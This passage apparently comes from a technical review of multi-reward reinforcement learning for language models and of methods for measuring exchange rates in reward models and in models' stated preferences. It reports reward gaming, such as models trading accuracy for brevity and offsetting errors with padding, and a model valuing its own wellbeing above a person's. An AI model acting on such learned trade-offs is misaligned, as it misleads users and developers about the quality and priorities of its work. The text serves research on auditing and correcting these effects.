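| CodeContests, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Too long | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Code with bugs | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO improves on GRPO, but less uniformly than the paper's summary suggests. Across three models and five sets of maths problems, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. In coding with three rewards, it reduced bugs and length but passed about as many tests as GRPO.

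The complaint about lost information combines two separate effects. Treating a total of 1 like a total of 2 is a defect. But *BalCapRL* (2026) also counts it as a loss when summing the rewards first gives the same advantage to two answers that earned different rewards but have equal totals. If the developers chose the weights carefully, they meant answers with equal totals to count equally, and an algorithm that separates them is weighting the rewards differently than intended.

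Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and the last is wrong and too long. With equal weights on correctness and length, GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the short ones 0.37, because correctness is rarer in this group. GDPO therefore favours correctness here even though the developer weighted the two equally. This probably helps when the rarer success is harder and more important, as in the maths experiments.

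### When an easy reward takes over

In the maths experiments, models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 steps, while their accuracy dropped. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit, but a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They conclude that an easy objective can dominate a hard one unless the difference in their weights is very large.

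The implied exchange rate between brevity and correctness partly explains this. If a short attempt is correct with probability q and a long one with probability p, the short attempt earns q + w on average, where w is the weight on brevity, and the long one earns p. The long attempt earns more only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. That is impossible with a weight of 1, and with a weight of 0.5 the extra reasoning would have to add more than 50 percentage points. Most of the weights tested therefore still favored short attempts on nearly every problem.

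Normalisation adds to the problem. When a question is hard, all the answers in a group may be wrong and differ only in length. Their rewards are then 0 and w, and GRPO's normalisation cancels w. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds the same effect with an added reward for agents that act over many steps. When the main reward doesn't vary, a smaller reward can still dominate the advantages. Changing the smaller reward's weight matters only if the two rewards vary by similar amounts.

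Liu and colleagues raised accuracy by rewarding brevity only when the answer is also correct, so that a short wrong answer earns nothing. With GDPO, this conditional reward raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect than it did without the condition.

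Even with this condition, the reward still trades accuracy against brevity. A short attempt now earns q(1 + w) on average, so with a weight of 1, a long attempt must be twice as likely to be correct to earn as much. With a weight of 0.25, it needs to be only 25% more likely to be correct, for example 50% instead of 40%.

*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition when training a model to turn music into computer code. Code that runs is rewarded for readability and faithfulness to the music, while code that doesn't run gets only a fixed penalty. The model first had to learn from examples of working code because it rarely produced any by itself. An assistant rewarded for helpfulness only when its answer is safe would also need to learn from examples first if it rarely gave safe answers.

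### What separate normalisation costs

GDPO divides each reward by its own spread within the group. Suppose one of four answers loses 0.1 points for a trivial format error, another loses 100 for severe harm, and the other two are faultless.

| | Reward for format | Reward for safety | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each faultless answer | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +1 |
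| Format error | −0.1 | 0 | +0.50 | −1 |
| Severe harm | 0 | −100 | −1.50 | −1 |

Normalising each reward separately penalises the format error and the severe harm equally, even though the designer made the harm's penalty a thousand times larger. Adding the rewards before normalising preserves the difference, but training then encourages an answer with a format error almost as much as a faultless one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes this as a large-scale reward dominating the denominator. The numerator keeps the relative weights, but the small reward has little influence.

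A larger weight on safety wouldn't fully restore the designer's intention, because the harmful answer would get the same normalised safety score whether it lost 1 point or 100. The larger weight would therefore penalise mild and severe harm equally.

The effective penalty for a violation also changes as the model improves. If eight answers in a group of 16 break a rule, a violation lowers an answer's score by about 1.9 standard deviations. If only one does, the violation lowers its score by 4. A developer might welcome a larger penalty as violations become rarer, but the increase would be the same for missing full stops as for dangerous advice.

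Training algorithms distort limits on the rate of violations less than they distort weights, because a Lagrange multiplier adjusts to whatever units the advantages are in. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) recommends normalising the reward and each penalty separately when using such limits. If the penalties are added to the reward before normalising, raising the multiplier on one constraint changes the standard deviation, and so changes the effective weight of every other constraint. Separate normalisation prevents this, and the paper reports that models kept to their limits better in a grid world, simulated driving and maths. It acknowledges that the method doesn't preserve the original objective. The multiplier that training settles on therefore no longer gives the penalty for a violation in units of the original reward.

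### Changing the weights during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the average reward is to its maximum and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Their method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths problems, with one training run per setting.

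It makes sense to stop rewarding a format that the model has mastered, but applying the same rule to safety would be dangerous. If γ is 1, and 99% of answers are safe and 40% are correct, the weight on safety falls to 0.01 of its original value and the weight on correctness to 0.6. Correctness then gets 60 times as much weight relative to safety as the developers intended, even though the remaining 1% of answers may include the most harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not protect objectives the model has already learned.

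*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. One estimates how much training on each objective contributes to overall improvement and adjusts the weights accordingly. It suits developers who have no exchange rate between objectives in mind, because the algorithm sets one.

The other method keeps the developers' weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model achieves a new combination of accuracy, brevity and clarity. This changes the size of the update but not how the rewards trade off against each other. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. Since the factor is the same for every answer in a group, it cancels and should have no effect. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% under one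 set of weights and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% under another. These differences look like chance unless the researchers used a version of GRPO without the division.

### Separate gradients and fixed units

Another approach calculates a separate gradient for each objective, which is the change to the model that would improve that objective fastest. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of these gradients. If two gradients broadly agree, the method makes their sizes more similar. If they conflict and the objectives have equal priority, it removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If they conflict and one objective has priority, as correctness does over length, it removes the opposing part only from the lower-priority gradient.

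In a test of helpfulness and safety, the method had higher average scores on both than GRPO, GDPO and a third method. In maths, it had the highest average accuracy, 66.7%, but its answers averaged 2,554 tokens, compared with 1,392 for the most concise method. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from a different trade-off between accuracy and length, although the method also did best on a measure that combines the two.

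With these rules, a developer states which objectives take priority instead of how much of one to trade for another, which is often easier. But the size of a gradient depends on how the model represents each objective, so equalising gradients is no closer to judging how much each objective matters than equalising standard deviations is.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) keep a closer link to the developers' weights. Their algorithm works directly with preference pairs for each objective and starts from the weighted sum of the gradients. It then adds a correction that favours neglected objectives, but caps each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point where training settles is also a stationary point of the original weighted sum, which means that training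 with the original weights alone would also stop there. The correction can still change the route training takes and which of several such points it reaches.

Developers can also fix the units before training by scoring answers to a calibration set of prompts, measuring the spread of each reward once, and dividing each reward by its measured spread throughout training. In their helpfulness and safety experiment, Fang and colleagues set aside calibration prompts and put the two advantages on a shared scale. Suppose the spread is 20 for safety and 0.05 for format. The severe harm in the table then has a penalty of 5 units, and the format error has a penalty of 2. This is far from the intended ratio of 1,000 to 1, but the distortion is the same in every group, so a weight of 400 on safety corrects it. The penalty for a mild harm that loses 1 point also stays at one hundredth of the penalty for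 the severe harm.

The drawback of training without normalisation within each group is that a rare severe harm produces a very large update. Training algorithms usually limit the size of each update for stability, so some of the intended penalty may still be lost.

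## Measuring the trade-offs trained models make

Training can change the intended weights, so a developer who wants to know a model's exchange rates has to measure them after training. A learned reward model is easier to measure because it scores any answer. A language model that talks to users doesn't give scores, so the developer has to infer its rates from its choices.

### Editing one attribute at a time

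One way to audit a reward model is to change a single attribute of an answer and see what happens to the score:

1. Collect answers to many prompts.
2. Make a copy of each answer with one more factual error, and another copy with 100 extra words that add no information.
3. Subtract the original answer's score from each copy's score. All three answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant for that prompt cancels.
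4. Average the changes for each kind of edit, and divide one average by the other.

If an extra error lowers the reward model's score by 0.6 on average and 100 words of padding raise it by 0.3, then 200 words of padding offset one error. A policy trained on this reward model can therefore make up for a mistake by padding its response.

Step 2 is the weak point, because whoever lengthens an answer may also make it friendlier or better organised. A placebo edit, which rewrites the answer without adding errors or length, gives a rough estimate of how much these unintended changes affect the score. If the placebo raises the score by 0.1 and the other edits include the same improvement, the real effects are −0.7 for an error and +0.2 for padding, so an error offsets 350 words of padding instead of 200.

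Averages also hide variation. An error in a date may affect the reward very differently from an error in a dose, and the first 100 extra words may raise it more than the tenth 100. It is safer to report a separate rate for each kind of error and each range of lengths.

An auditor can use the reward model to score a useful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and calculate the exchange rate between penalties and rewards from the gaps between the scores. The auditor can then ask people whether they accept that rate. This method compares whole answers because a small edit cannot turn a useful answer into a refusal.

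### Regression on several attributes

An auditor who can't edit answers can record the attributes of existing ones and fit an equation to their scores, for example:

score = constant for the prompt + 0.3 × length − 0.6 × errors

where length is in hundreds of words. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.6/0.3, so an error again offsets 200 words. The same regression works on raters' choices if the left side is the log-odds of choosing one answer and the right side uses the differences between the two answers' attributes.

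Economists estimate willingness to pay in much the same way, for example by dividing the coefficient on a hotel room's view by the coefficient on its price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from language models' choices, and cites earlier evidence that models' choices between money and comfort have irregular boundaries. A ratio of two coefficients would summarise such choices badly because it assumes a constant rate of trade-off.

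Correlated attributes are the main difficulty. Suppose the reward model also gives 0.5 points for each bulleted list, and answers have on average 0.4 more lists for every extra 100 words. If the auditor leaves lists out of the equation, the length coefficient includes their effect and rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. An error then seems to offset only 120 words instead of 200, a 40% drop in the estimated rate, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

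Adding lists to the regression separates their effect from that of length if there are enough long answers without lists and short answers with them. If length and lists have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each coefficient is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Editing answers to vary length and lists independently avoids this problem. But regression uses answers as people or models wrote them, so the best check is probably to do both and see whether the results agree.

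### Exchange rates in a language model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured exchange rates in the choices of language models themselves. They warn against confusing these with the reward model used in training. Their method has five steps:

1. Write outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country and N varies.
2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. Ask about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.
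3. Fit a mean utility and a spread to each outcome, using the same bell-curve formula as the distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues.
4. For each good X, fit a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the mean utilities. Leave out goods that the curve fits badly.
5. Find the quantities at which two goods' curves have the same height.

They report that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued roughly ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. It also ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Pirate Wires, a news site, puts the gap between Nigerian and American lives in the same experiment at about 20 to 1. In other comparisons, GPT-4o valued about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist's, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

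### What "ten to one" means on a logarithmic curve

If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, step 5 gives

exchange rate = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

where b₁ − b₂ is the gap in utility between one life in each country. The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so it matters enormously.

With a slope of 0.5, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 1.15. If the noise in the difference between two outcomes has a standard deviation of 1, the model would pick the favoured country 87% of the time when each option saves one life. With a slope of 0.1, the same rate requires a gap of only 0.23, and the model would pick the favoured country 59% of the time. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a slight one in a model that barely responds to the number of lives.

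When two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the quantity. Suppose one life in country 1 equals one in country 2, but the slopes are 0.5 and 0.4. Then 100 lives in country 1 equal about 316 in country 2, and 10,000 equal 100,000. If the questions covered no more than 1,000 lives, the last figure is extrapolated entirely from the fitted curve. Excluding goods with a poor fit doesn't solve this, because fit is measured only at the quantities in the questions.

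A logarithmic curve also has a strange consequence if its heights are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The average of ln 1 and ln 100 is ln 10, so saving ten people for certain would be exactly as good as a coin flip between saving one and saving 100. Few people would accept that as a fair trade. Mazeika and colleagues do find that larger models' ratings of lotteries are closer to the average utility of the prizes, but that evidence is about lotteries in general.

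### Option order and the missing "no preference"

Models often pick the option with a particular letter, even when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this when they are indifferent but have to choose. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted other choices better.

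This explains the car example well, but averaging can hide how small an effect is. If a model picks "A" 98% of the time when A is a Japanese life and 80% of the time when A is an American one, it picks the Japanese life 59% of the time on average. The option's letter influences the choice far more than nationality does, yet on a curve with a slope of 0.1, that 59% translates to an exchange rate of ten to one.

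*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests how GPT-4o's answers change when it can decline to choose. The model compared saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original experiment. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When a five-point scale added "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose that option for every pair.

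This study averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so it can't show what happens to the ten-to-one figure. The result also has more than one possible explanation. GPT-4o may have been indifferent and broken ties in a patterned way when it had to choose. Or it may have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to such a question, while still leaning one way in decisions that don't look like a survey. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny favouring one country if asked outright.

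A sharper test would keep the neutral option and make the numbers unequal. At a fitted rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person, GPT-4o should prefer saving one Japanese person to saving five Americans. If it chose the five Americans or "no preference", the fitted rate would be wrong about a choice it is supposed to describe.

### Wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues ran many consistency checks. They translated the questions from English into six languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, changed the option labels and put pages of software logs before the questions. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. These results make it very unlikely that the choices are random.

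The correlations are less informative about exchange rates. The main list of outcomes runs from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model that keeps such extremes far apart will show a high correlation even if it changes the order of outcomes that are fairly close together, such as lives in different countries.

The question is also ambiguous, because the model must choose which state of the world it would prefer without being told that the people in the other option die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news, and news that a patient in a poor country recovered from a terminal illness might suggest that healthcare there has improved. In an informal rerun with GPT-4o, preferences between nationalities were much weaker when the options also stated who would die.

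Some rates seem to depend more on the words used for a group than on the people in it. In another informal test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in a list about immigration and "illegal aliens" below all but one, although the two terms refer to much the same people.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a more systematic test on five models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before choosing, and each pair got 20 votes in every context.

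The broad order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also varied across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In the school essay context, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, compared with none when it had no context.

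Part of the 2.47 figure is sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even when context has no effect. Trhlik and colleagues sensibly set the utility of "no change" to zero, but ratios become very unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The factor of 2.47 also can't be applied to the ten-to-one rate, because it is a ratio of utilities, not a number of lives read from a curve. The changes in rank don't have these problems, and they also suggest that context has an effect.

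### Newer models

No repeat of the country experiment seems to settle whether current models still show the GPT-4o pattern. Informal repeats on 2025 models, which also compared racial groups, gave inconsistent results. GPT-5's answers implied about equal value for most groups but about a twentieth of that value for white people, while the answers from xAI's Grok 4 Fast implied about equal value for all groups. The doubts about wording apply to these figures too.

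The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models give a brief reason before each choice, and the questions are worded in several ways, which is an improvement. But the dashboard ranks countries on whether the model trusts them and would welcome their growing influence, and no question varies a quantity. The scores are Elo ratings, so they measure how reliably the model picks one country over another, not how strongly it prefers that country.

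### Whether stated choices predict behaviour

Even a stable rate would matter little if it applied only to questions about hypothetical outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

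Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written under the first condition, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| Highly ranked outcome vs. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" vs. "a skilled writer" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |
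| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7–53.6%). The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The results for harmful outcomes also show that a promised consequence can affect the work, at least when the consequence is one most models have probably learned to refuse.

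This is strong evidence against one way that preferences could affect behaviour, but there are others, such as biasing the advice a model gives. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their stated preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist at it depends on who receives the money. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's result unless preferences affect persistence and quality differently.

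*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) checks the numbers more directly by fitting models' preferences to their answers to direct questions, then using those preferences to predict their behaviour in the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. Predictions and behaviour differed most consistently in how much money the model itself ended up with. The mismatches for the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

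Developers should measure the rate in the decisions the system will make. If an assistant will advise a charity on where to spend money, an auditor can give it realistic proposals that differ only in cost, country and number of people helped, then run a regression on its recommendations.

### Tracing a rate back to training

Measuring a rate in a trained model doesn't reveal where the rate came from. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences of large models converge because the models share pre-training data, the text a model learns from before any human feedback. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the differences between contexts come from pre-training. Both ideas are plausible, but neither group trained models on different data to test them.

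Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can change a model's choices. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This result does not show how the model's original preferences arose.

Comparing the same rate at several stages can help locate where a trade-off changed. Suppose a regression on raters' choices shows that an error offsets 400 words of padding, but the reward model trained on those choices has a rate of 200. Relative to padding, the reward model penalizes errors half as much as the raters did. The comparison doesn't show why, and the cause could be correlated attributes in the data or a model too small to detect the errors.

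An auditor with access to the language model from before and after training on those rewards can also measure the trade-off it learned. If training reached the best policy under the usual penalty for drift, the reward difference between two answers to the same prompt is β times the change in their log-odds during training. Suppose training tripled the odds of an answer without the error relative to the same answer with it, and multiplied the odds of an answer with 100 words of padding relative to the original by 1.5. The ratio of the two reward differences is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7, because β cancels. The policy has therefore learned a rate of about 270 words per error. The reward model's rate was 200, so something in the reinforcement learning step, such as normalisation within groups or stopping training early, has changed it again.

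To identify the cause, the developers have to change one thing and retrain. They could add comparisons between answers that differ only in length and retrain the reward model. If the model's rate rises from 200 words to about 400, the original data probably didn't separate length from accuracy well enough. If the rate stays at 200, they can try a larger reward model on the same data.
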